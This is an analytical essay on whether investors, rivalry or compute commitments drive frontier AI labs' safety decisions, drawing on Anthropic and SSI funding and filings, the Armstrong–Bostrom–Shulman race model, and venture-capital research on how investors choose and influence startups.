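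Nvidia studied SSI's confidential research before investing, and SSI announced that the deal would let it multiply its computing power by ten within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," SSI wrote in a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). As a strategic investor, Nvidia had its own reasons for the deal. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and the partnership moved it toward Nvidia's. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business paper Globes, suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

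A month later, SSI's promise to release nothing along the way looked doubtful. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said SSI planned to launch its first model by about the end of August 2026. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz said he had been given access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release, and people quickly guessed it was SSI's. Globes reported an estimate that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product.

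If the estimate is right, it counts heavily against this view, because these investors had put money into a company that told them not to expect a product. But Globes doesn't say whose estimate it was or which investors were pressing for a release. Sutskever may also have wanted to release something once the research worked, whatever the shareholders thought. A release would break the original promise only if the model fell short of the safe superintelligence that SSI set out to build, which seems likely for a first language model.

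### What happens when later money dwarfs the first

The main objection to this view is that the investors a promise attracts soon lose their influence. Suppose investors who share a founder's mission own 60% of a lab after its first round. If new investors then buy a fifth of the enlarged company in each of four more rounds, the early backers will lose their majority in the first of these and own about 25% after the last. Frontier labs have needed many rounds, each usually much larger than the last, and few investors who share the mission can afford to buy enough shares each time to maintain their percentage.

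Selling in protest doesn't help much. If an early backer sells because the lab has broken a promise, the buyer is probably someone who minds less. The sale might lower the share price for a while, but when plenty of investors want shares, the founder will hardly notice. A backer who keeps the shares can still complain, and a public complaint could hurt the lab's reputation with staff and customers. That gives a small group of committed backers some influence even when they have few votes.

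Anthropic has tried to protect its mission from this kind of dilution. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The company's strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares, and its founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters. Investors learn about these arrangements before they buy, so those who can't accept them can choose not to invest.

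This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it changes the argument. If founders and trustees keep the promise, the lab needs only shareholders who will tolerate it, not ones who would defend it. Such shareholders are easier to find, but they are no help if the founders change their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees would help in that case either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

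### What Anthropic's early backers thought it had promised

There is a long-running dispute over whether Anthropic kept faith with its early backers. Critics allege that Amodei gave them the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capability. As the backers understood it, Anthropic would build powerful models for safety research but release one only after a competitor had released something equally capable, so that it could study the most advanced AI without giving anyone else a reason to hurry. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own account was more capable than its rivals' models.

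The evidence is mostly people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, reportedly took what Amodei said as a commitment. The critics say that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested, had the same impression. So did a writer who discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022. Three people are unlikely to have invented the same policy independently, although they may have heard about it from one another as well as from Amodei.

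Anthropic's conduct at the time fits their recollection. It finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it later released Claude to the public, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But Anthropic was explaining a decision it had already made, and it did not promise to treat later models the same way.

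Some employees have replied informally that staying behind the frontier was never an explicit policy or commitment, though it may have been one of the company's priorities at the time. Both sides could be telling the truth. Amodei might have described a current plan that listeners mistook for a permanent one, or made a commitment and later changed course. The critics also suggest that he may have been deliberately vague to reassure people with money, but memories of a conversation can't establish what he intended.

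The difference may not have mattered much to the early backers. Nobody has produced a written version of the promise, and without one it is hard to see how an investor could have enforced it. The case supports the idea that talk of restraint attracts money from people who want restraint, but gives little support to the idea that they can then insist on it.

Anthropic described its plans very differently when it filed to sell shares to the public. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Investors who read the prospectus therefore had much less reason than the early backers to expect the company to stay behind the frontier.

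## The case that competition and computing costs matter more than investors

If a charity that cared only about preventing disasters bought every share in Anthropic, it would inherit commitments to pay about $900 billion over the next two decades, mostly for computing. OpenAI and Google would still be releasing models, and Anthropic's customers could switch to them at short notice. The charity might want an extra year of safety tests, but it would still need revenue to meet those commitments. On this view, every frontier lab faces the same rivals and similar costs, so it makes and drops much the same promises whoever owns it.

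People inside the labs often blame competition, as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, did when the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. They have an interest in blaming their rivals, but the argument doesn't depend on their word. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the race as a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off cooperating but each believes it should keep racing.

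### A race without investors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7 scores 0.2 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3. The winner's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

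Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε gets

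gain = (ε/μ) × s × e

loss = ε × (1/n)

The gain arises because the cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The loss arises because the team might have won anyway, and a disaster is now more likely if it does. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. When e and μ are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With more rivals, a team is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling. A higher μ makes everyone safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

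Teams also become less careful as they learn more about their own and each other's capability. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose full safety if neither knows anything about capability. If each knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 33%, because a weak team knows it can win only by skimping on safety. If both know everything, the risk is 42%. A runner-up that gains nothing from a rival's success will accept any risk to overtake it, so a leader who is ahead by 0.3 will lose if it chooses a safety level above 0.3. This complicates disclosure commitments, since a lab that publishes its test results may also show its rivals how far it has got.

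Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, a larger field makes it more likely that a very capable team wins, and such a team has little need to cut corners on safety.

The teams in the model have no owners, lenders or share prices, yet safety still falls, so rivalry alone could be enough to make labs careless. Whether it does depends on how closely AI development resembles a race with one prize. Real labs sell competing products at the same time, and a careful lab that comes second can still do well financially. Some safety work also improves products, whereas in the model it only slows a team down.

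If this view is right, new shareholders would achieve less than an agreement among the labs. Felstead suggests that labs could test each other's models, share reports of accidents and agree to pause together if a model crosses a danger threshold. Competition law may discourage such agreements, because regulators usually object when rivals agree to produce less.

### Where investors could enter the model

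Investors' interests are most naturally represented by e, which measures how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster. In a race with one prize, a shareholder whose only stake is in one lab gets nothing if a rival wins. The shareholder also gets nothing if the lab causes a disaster that bankrupts it, and limited liability means they pay nothing for the damage. The two outcomes are equally bad for this shareholder, so e is 1. A pension fund with shares in every lab gets paid whoever wins, so its e is close to 0.

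Lower enmity between teams could lead them to take much more care over safety. The model gives an example with three teams, none of which knows its own or its rivals' capability, and with μ, the importance of capability relative to safety, set to 1. The safety level is 1/3 when enmity (e) is 1, 2/3 when e is 1/2, and 1, or full safety, when e is 1/3.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their model can also be solved for teams that differ. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team's owners stop minding who wins, that team chooses full safety. Its rival can then cut fewer corners and still stay ahead, so it raises its own safety level to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to about 12%, even though the careful team wins only one race in three. If the first team's enmity falls only to 0.5, the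 risk still drops to about 28%.

Even in a model built to show the dangers of competition, changing the preferences of one lab's owners can make a large difference, but only if the rival believes the change is real. Founders and staff may also distrust the other labs and badly want to win. Promises of low enmity can likewise come from a lab rather than its shareholders. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

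### Bills that arrive whether or not a model comes out

Compute commitments would put pressure on a lab even if it had no rivals. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion over the life of its contracts, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must still pay the difference.

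These contracts are hard to get out of. Anthropic can't cancel the Amazon deal unless Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic's deal with Microsoft is similar, although it can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Neither exception would apply if Anthropic held back a model because it looked dangerous. The main relief is that payments are due only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so they are delayed if a data center is late.

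Customers have made no comparable promise to Anthropic. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had fixed commitments of about $266 billion, roughly 25 times the $10.8 billion or so of future sales it had under contract. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

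According to the prospectus, models released in the previous six months produced over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports total revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter, so the new models earned more than $13.5 billion.

Anthropic wouldn't have lost all of this by releasing nothing for six months. Many customers would have kept using the older models, and how many left would have depended on what rivals released. If every lab had paused together, customers would have had no better model to switch to. The 80% figure therefore shows that customers move quickly to the newest model, which makes falling behind dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how much a lab would lose if every lab paused.

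The bills also grow over time. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages about $117 billion a year after the first year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. It also has to pay staff and other costs, so it would need to raise more money before long.

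Anthropic could afford a short delay. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its public offering added about $79 billion before fees. If a three-month delay cost it half a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $8.5 billion, or 4% of those funds. Safety researchers could use the computing it had already paid for during the delay. Computing costs therefore help explain why a lab would refuse to stop indefinitely, but they are a weak reason to skip a few weeks of tests.

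Amodei also said in December 2025 that Anthropic allows for slow growth by basing its computing purchases on a revenue scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that he expected revenue to be higher about nine times in ten. If the forecasts are accurate, the company should have some room to slow down. But he said this before Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts, and a forecast for such a young business could easily be wrong.

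### Why the reported totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's spending commitments at between $266 billion and $900 billion. The figures differ mostly because they were calculated at different times and only some included leases. The October prospectus gave no total, so journalists added up figures from separate passages. Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and Kahn reached different totals on the same day.

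| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $266 billion | Fixed commitments at June 30 | Prospectus |
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in early November | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from all major partners in October | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of computing contracts plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting in 2028 or later | Forlini |
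| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Rough total from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases in the November 2 filing | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases in the November 10 filing | EconoTimes |

In October, when Google's minimum was $114.5 billion, the minimums for the three cloud companies totaled $269.4 billion. Computing from SpaceX, at up to $120.5 billion, raises that to $389.9 billion, and contracts with smaller suppliers bring the cloud total to at least $475 billion. Kahn's $750 billion is probably the sum of that $475 billion, the $150 billion at the top of the range for later capacity, and $125.2 billion of leases for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic.

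The $900.9 billion figure is the best overall because it is the most recent and comes from the company's own filing, but it may still be too low. Sean notes that the filing's table of obligations leaves out the Google chip capacity for 2028 to 2031. Including it would take the total past $1 trillion.

### Labs with a parent company to pay for them

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab don't depend on venture funds, so comparing them with the independent labs can help separate the effects of rivalry from those of venture investors. If rivalry drives conduct, these two labs should publish similar safety frameworks to the independent labs, release models about as often and loosen their promises when competitors do. They should be noticeably more patient if venture investors are the main cause of haste. Meta is especially useful here because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so its other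 shareholders can't force it to hurry.

Comparing Google DeepMind with Anthropic could also help separate the effects of rivalry from those of computing costs. Google owns many of its data centers and designs its own chips. If DeepMind delayed a model, Google could use the spare chips for other products or rent them out, whereas Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum if it delayed one. DeepMind should therefore find it easier to wait if computing costs matter most, but owning the chips should make little difference if rivalry does.

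*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. It concludes that competition can weaken ethics oversight even where formal review remains. Reviewers lose authority, have less time and find it harder to take a concern to someone who can act on it. A shared pattern among companies with such different owners is what we would expect if competition matters more than investors.

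The evidence is limited, though. Frimpong chose only companies under intense competition, so the study has no company under less competition to compare them with. It also relies on public disputes and doesn't try to establish cause and effect. Labs facing the same competition also don't behave identically, since outside graders give their safety policies quite different scores.

Labs financed by a parent company still have investors. Alphabet and Meta have public shareholders who care about profits, and even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). These labs' behavior can show whether labs rush even without venture money, but not how a lab would behave without financial pressure.

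### Investors may matter before the bills arrive

The charity at the start of this section bought Anthropic after the company had signed its contracts, so the company's options look narrower than they once were. Anthropic couldn't have made such large commitments without investors willing to back it. When it raised $65 billion in 2026, its finance chief said the money would pay for computing as well as safety research and products, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*. With different investors several years earlier, Anthropic might have become a smaller company with smaller bills.

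Anthropic was also a paying customer of some of these investors. Cloud providers invested $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. The announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state fund, lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the other backers. Forlini explains that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, competitors and customers all at once.

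Such investors can influence a lab through its contracts, even if they hold non-voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit line from Amazon that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity. In another arrangement, a separate company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which has its own computing agreement with Anthropic, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Both Amazon and Broadcom can benefit from Anthropic's continued expansion without a board seat.

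Defenders of the competition view can answer that a lab that refused investors' money would have fallen behind. That may be true, but it changes the claim. If only labs that accept huge computing bills stay at the frontier, frontier labs will look alike partly because the others have dropped out, and investors would still have helped decide which labs stayed.

Anthropic also has large bills from suppliers that aren't known to be investors. Forlini describes SpaceX's deals with Anthropic, worth up to $120.5 billion, which is more than Amazon's minimum, but doesn't mention a SpaceX stake in the company. If other suppliers demand terms as strict as those of the cloud companies that invested, Anthropic's need for computing explains the bills better than its choice of shareholders does.

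Investors can affect the race without pressuring any existing lab, because funding researchers who leave to start a competitor may add another team. With e and μ at 1 and no information about capability, going from two labs to three cuts the safety level in the race model from 1/2 to 1/3, even if every investor urges every lab to go slowly.

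## Do investors choose startups by what founders claim?

The argument that bold claims attract investors who want speed holds only if what founders say affects who invests, and if investors who like risk respond to it more than others do. There are too few frontier labs to test this statistically. But venture funds have backed thousands of ordinary startups, and economists have studied how the funds choose them.

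### What investors look at

Jang and Kaplan studied a Chicago fund that closely analyzed 366 startups between 2015 and 2021 and invested in 114 of them. The fund scored each startup on its team, product, market (size, growth and competition) and exit prospects, including the chance that another company would buy it.

If two of these startups had the same scores on everything except team, the one that ranked 20 percentile points higher on team was about 5 percentage points more likely to get an investment. Product mattered just as much, and exit prospects slightly less. The market score made a difference of only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

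Of the four scores, the market score is the closest to a founder's claim about how big the company could become, so the fund doesn't seem to have been swayed by big promises. But bold claims could have raised the other scores. The team score was based partly on the founders' passion for the business, and founders who predict enormous success probably seem more passionate.

The team score predicted which startups would raise at least $1 million, but not which would raise $10 million or more. The product score did predict the larger sums, and startups that scored high on both product and market were roughly three times as likely to raise $25 million. Jang and Kaplan suggest that the fund focused too much on the founders and too little on the business.

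The fund's first investment in a startup averaged about $110,000, and at that stage a startup has little to show except its founders and a plan. A new AI lab is in roughly the same position, but an investor considering a billion-dollar stake in an established lab can try its models and look at its revenue. If founders' claims affect who invests, the effect is probably strongest in the first round or two.

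In *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014) used an experiment on AngelList, a website where startups look for money, to test what interests investors. Over eight weeks in 2013, they sent 16,981 emails about 21 real startups to 4,494 investors. Every email described the startup's idea and how much it wanted to raise, and could also include facts about its founding team, current investors, and traction, meaning its revenue or growth in users. AngelList normally showed these facts only if they were impressive, for example if a founder had studied at Stanford or worked at Google. The researchers hid some of these facts at random, so different investors got different emails about the same startup.

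Investors clicked through to the startup's profile from 16.5% of the emails they opened. The table shows how much each kind of information added to that rate.

| Information in the email | Effect in the experiment | Apparent effect in AngelList's normal emails |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Traction | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Current investors | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

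The right-hand column uses only the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, with every impressive fact included. A study without an experiment would have had only these emails to analyze, and would have made the team and traction look about twice as important. Startups with impressive founders probably also tend to have better ideas, which attract some of the clicks.

In the experiment, only the effect of the team was statistically significant. But the estimated effect of traction was 1.6 points, not far below the team's 2.2, so the experiment is better evidence that investors care about the team than that they ignore traction. Bernstein and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2017.

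Clicking is also only an early step towards investing. Bernstein said in *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman, 2015) that an early-stage investor might see 1,000 business plans a year, take 50 meetings and fund two companies. Still, investors who clicked were 15 percentage points more likely than others to ask for an introduction, and 3 to 6 points more likely to invest.

One result looks a little like sorting. Investors who had never backed a startup, about 18% of the sample, responded to all three kinds of information, while experienced investors responded only to the team. So a startup that advertises its growth may attract extra interest mainly from novices. This shows that a message can appeal to some investors more than others, though inexperience isn't the same as an appetite for risk.

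This fits what happened at Safe Superintelligence, where investors paid billions for a stake in a company with a famous founder and no product. But that case doesn't show how they would have responded to the same founder with a more modest plan. The AngelList experiment didn't test this either, because every investor who received an email about a startup read the same description of its idea.

Founders also choose their investors. In *How Venture Capitalists and Startups Bet on Each Other*, Ebrahimian and Zhang (2023) had roughly 70 American venture investors rate more than 1,200 invented startups, and roughly 400 founders rate more than 8,000 invented investors. Most participants had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their answers to recommend real startups or investors to them. The investors favored people who had founded companies before. The founders favored investors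 who had run startups themselves, and funds that were large and had done well. The founders also cared a lot about how likely the investor was to invest in them.

Ebrahimian and Zhang then used these ratings to estimate how bargaining power depends on the number of investors. In their model, doubling the number of active venture investors makes the average startup 50% better off and the average investor 30% worse off, because founders can more easily turn down offers. Popular labs have had plenty of offers, so their lists of shareholders may reflect the founders' preferences as much as the investors'. But the study's main results concern experience, fund size and past returns, not how much a founder would give up to get a patient investor.

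### Exaggerated claims and the missing experiment

Some startups exaggerate what their AI does. For its report *The State of AI* (2019), the London venture firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in Europe and found no evidence that AI was important to what about 40% of them offered. It also found that startups with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more in their funding rounds than other technology startups.

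The comparison doesn't show that a company could have raised more simply by calling itself an AI company. Outside databases had applied the AI label to many of these companies, so the founders hadn't necessarily lied. Real AI companies may also need more money than other startups.

Fraud cases provide more direct evidence that false claims can raise money. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

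A frontier lab would struggle to deceive investors in this way, because anyone can test a model it has released. Forecasts are harder to check, such as a claim that the model's successor will run a company in three years. Research on startups that overstate their current technology therefore has limited relevance to the labs, whose boldest claims are about the future.

No published study appears to have tested whether bolder capability claims attract investors who are more willing to take risks. This is a serious gap, since the first view depends on that being true. The research described so far shows that investors respond to information about a company in different ways, but not that a founder who promises superintelligence ends up with different shareholders from one who promises good software.

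Researchers could test this on small startups. In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, researchers sent 80,000 emails pitching fictitious startups to 28,000 investors, randomizing each founder's apparent gender and race. Women got 9% more interested replies than men with identical projects, and Asian founders got 6% more than white ones. A similar experiment could keep the founder the same and vary how bold the forecast is. Researchers could then look up the past investments of everyone who replied, to see whether the bolder forecast attracted people who usually back riskier companies.

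Even a clear result would only partly apply to frontier labs, because very few investors can put billions of dollars into a company, and they don't find their investments through emails from strangers.

### When investors accept more risk

Investors' appetite for risk can change. *Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking* (Campello and Junqueira, 2025) studies what happened when the US government cut the capital gains tax on some startup investments in 2009 and abolished it the next year. The tax break applied to new shares in companies with less than $50 million in assets, in industries such as technology and manufacturing, if investors held the shares for five years. Using data on about 158,000 investor-startup pairs, the paper compares eligible industries with ineligible ones, before and after the change, and shares held for more than five years with shares held for less.

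Once the tax break applied, venture funds' new investments in eligible industries were 50% more likely to be in companies that were still testing their product, and twice as likely to be in companies operating in secret. Failures rose by 71%, which would raise the usual rate from about 2% a year to 3.4%. The chance of a startup reaching a valuation of $1 billion rose by 27%. Angel investors, who invest their own money, could claim the same tax break but didn't take more risk. Corporations didn't either, but they weren't eligible, so their behavior here isn't evidence of how much risk strategic investors will take.

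Campello and Junqueira think venture funds reacted differently because of how their managers earn money. Suppose a manager invests $10 million of other people's money and keeps 20% of any profit. A startup certain to return $12 million earns the manager $400,000. A risky startup has a 50% chance of returning $24 million and otherwise returns nothing, so it also returns $12 million on average. But the manager gets $2.8 million if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so the manager earns $1.4 million on average. An angel investor would make the same average profit from either startup. Real funds usually set losses on some investments against gains on others before paying the manager, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

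The funds don't seem to have pushed the companies they had already invested in to take more risk. They were no more likely to hold voting rights on a startup's board, and the startups didn't replace their chief executives more often. This suggests that the funds changed which startups they chose, although advice given in private wouldn't show up in the data. The comparison by holding period is also a little hard to interpret, because how long an investor keeps its shares depends partly on how well the company does.

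This research supports the idea that the kind of investor a company has matters. But the funds changed their behavior because of a tax rule, and there is no sign that founders had started making bolder claims. The companies were also tiny compared with a frontier lab.

The amount of money available affects risk-taking too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those that did so in a hot market, when funds were backing a lot of startups, were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that went public were worth more on the day they listed and had more patents. This suggests that investors were taking bigger risks. The common explanation that investors get careless in a boom and back worse companies doesn't fit as well, because the successes should then have been smaller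 too.

A new technology could also create both the boom and the risky startups. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and other large institutions often set an overall amount to invest in private companies, so venture funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do, whether or not there are exciting startups to back. Startups funded when venture funds had more money for this reason were still riskier. The same investors also chose riskier startups in hot markets than in cold ones, and this pattern was especially clear among the most experienced investors.

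In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest a reason for this. A very novel company may need several more funding rounds before it earns anything, so its first investors worry about whether anyone will fund the later ones. If a company needs three more rounds and has a 70% chance of raising each, it has only a 34% chance of raising them all. If a boom increases the chance for each round to 95%, the chance of raising all three is 86%. Investors who would otherwise have refused a founder's plan may therefore accept the same plan during a boom.

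Investing more in a boom isn't always reckless. According to *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, funds with a lot of experience in an industry increased their investments the most when the stock market was doing well, and their success rate fell only slightly.

Frontier labs have raised most of their money during an AI boom. A boom gives founders more reason to make bold claims and makes investors more willing to take risks. Bold claims and risk-tolerant investors could therefore become more common together even if investors ignored the claims. When money is easy to raise, risk-tolerant investors are less likely to concentrate in the boldest labs, for the reasons the two-plan example showed, but the owners of every lab may become more tolerant of risk.

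### Telling choice from influence

*How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen 2007) found that startups with more experienced investors are more likely to go public. Those investors may help startups succeed, may invest in better startups to begin with (which Sørensen calls sorting), or both. Sørensen separated the two effects using information about the other investors in the market.

Suppose two cities each produce one strong and one weak startup every year, and the more experienced of each city's two investors always gets the strong one. In the first city, a veteran's startups go public 45% of the time and a novice's 15% of the time. In the second city, a veteran with the same experience competes with someone more experienced and so gets the weak startups, only 25% of which go public.

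The two veterans help companies equally well, so the 20-point difference between them must come from having the strong startup instead of the weak one. In the first city, the veteran beats the novice by 30 points. The stronger startup accounts for 20 of these, and the veteran's better help accounts for the other 10.

Sørensen applied this reasoning to a model of a whole market. He estimated that sorting mattered almost twice as much as influence in explaining why some investors' companies went public more often.

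The method only works if the star affects which startup the veteran gets but not what happens afterwards, and if the two cities produce similar startups. The model also assumes that better investors end up with better companies, but people choose each other for other reasons too. Bengtsson and Hsu (2012), in *Ethnic Matching in the U.S. Venture Capital Market*, found that venture investors were more likely to back founders of their own ethnicity, and that these investments tended to do worse. A founder and an investor who both worry about AI might likewise choose each other for reasons that have little to do with the company's quality.

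Sørensen's estimate is about which companies went public, so it doesn't show that investors account for a third of the differences in how labs treat safety. An investor who is good at preparing a company for the stock market may have no effect on its safety tests. But the estimate is a reason to doubt claims that a lab's behavior is due entirely to its investors, since sorting accounted for most of the gap in the one case where we have a number.

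The records of the Chicago fund allow a simpler check. The table covers startups in the fund's target region, the American Midwest.

| | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups the fund didn't analyze closely | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Startups it analyzed but turned down | 61% | 15% | 5% |
| Startups it invested in | 88% | 32% | 13% |

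The startups the fund analyzed but turned down did better than the ones it hadn't analyzed. The fund never owned a stake in either group, so its influence as an owner can't explain the difference. The startups it invested in did better still. Jang and Kaplan think this was also mostly due to good selection, because the fund rarely took a board seat and many of the startups it turned down got money and advice from other funds.

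*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) compares investors who only just made the Midas List, Forbes magazine's annual ranking of the 100 best venture investors, with those who only just missed it. The two groups are probably about equally good, but only those on the list become famous. Those who made it went on to make about 0.13 more successful new investments over the next few years than those who missed it, but the startups they already owned did no better than before. Fame therefore seems to have got them into better deals without making them more helpful. Forbes doesn't publish the names of the people who just missed, so Jackson and Strebulaev had to reconstruct the ranking, and they correctly predicted which American investors would make the list only about 60% of the time.

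An investor's reputation can also change a company, even if the investor does nothing. In an experiment on a job site for startups, described in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues told some job seekers, chosen at random, that a startup had a top-tier investor. The same startup got significantly more interest when job seekers knew this. A lab's shareholders might similarly affect its conduct, without leaving any trace in board minutes, if people who care about safety prefer to work for a lab with backers they trust.

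*Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measured how tolerant each venture fund was by how long it had kept funding startups that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant backers produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Tian and Wang also tested whether the tolerant funds had simply picked more inventive companies, and concluded that this didn't explain the result. If they are right, patient investors change what companies do.

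A lab that wants to slow down needs investors who will let it hold back a working model, and investors who tolerate failed experiments may not accept that. When an experiment fails, the lab has nothing to sell, and the investor can only decide whether to pay for another attempt. When a lab holds back a model that works, it gives up revenue it could have had immediately, and a rival may take its customers.

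## Who funded the leading labs, and on what claims

If bold claims attract investors who want speed, the labs' funding histories should show these investors arriving soon after a lab began promising more. If they arrived before the claims changed, or while the claims stayed the same, something else probably attracted them.

The figures vary in reliability. Those for Anthropic's public offering come from its closing announcement and its prospectus, and a company can be sued for errors in a prospectus. Most of the others come from less formal company announcements, and the ones marked "reported" come from journalists. Even filings need careful reading. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that the $1 billion maximum offering size in Anthropic's October filing was only a placeholder for calculating a fee.

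### Anthropic

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Main claim around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Undisclosed | Jaan Tallinn | Research comes first |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Undisclosed | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX | Studying safety requires large models |
| Late 2022 | $300 million (reported) | Undisclosed | Google | No new public claim |
| Spring 2023 | $450 million | $4.1 billion (reported) | Spark Capital | The leaders of 2025–26 may be impossible to catch (leaked) |
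| 2023–2024 | $8 billion | None (convertible notes) | Amazon | Dangerous models will wait for safeguards |
| Early 2024 | $750 million | $18.4 billion (reported) | Menlo Ventures | Claude 3 Opus beats rivals' models |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | Very powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028 (reported) |
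| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | Powerful AI brings five kinds of danger |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Investors included cloud companies and memory-chip makers | A more powerful class of model will be widely available within weeks |
| November 2026 | $119.5 billion, including $2 billion for existing holders | About $1.5 trillion | Public shareholders, chip and cloud companies | AI could bring "an age of miracles" |

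When Anthropic announced its first funding round, it said that it expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" and that its investors supported its mission (Anthropic, 2021). Besides Tallinn, the investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had a team of about 40 when it announced its second round, and it said the money would pay for the computing it needed to study how safety problems emerge as models grow.

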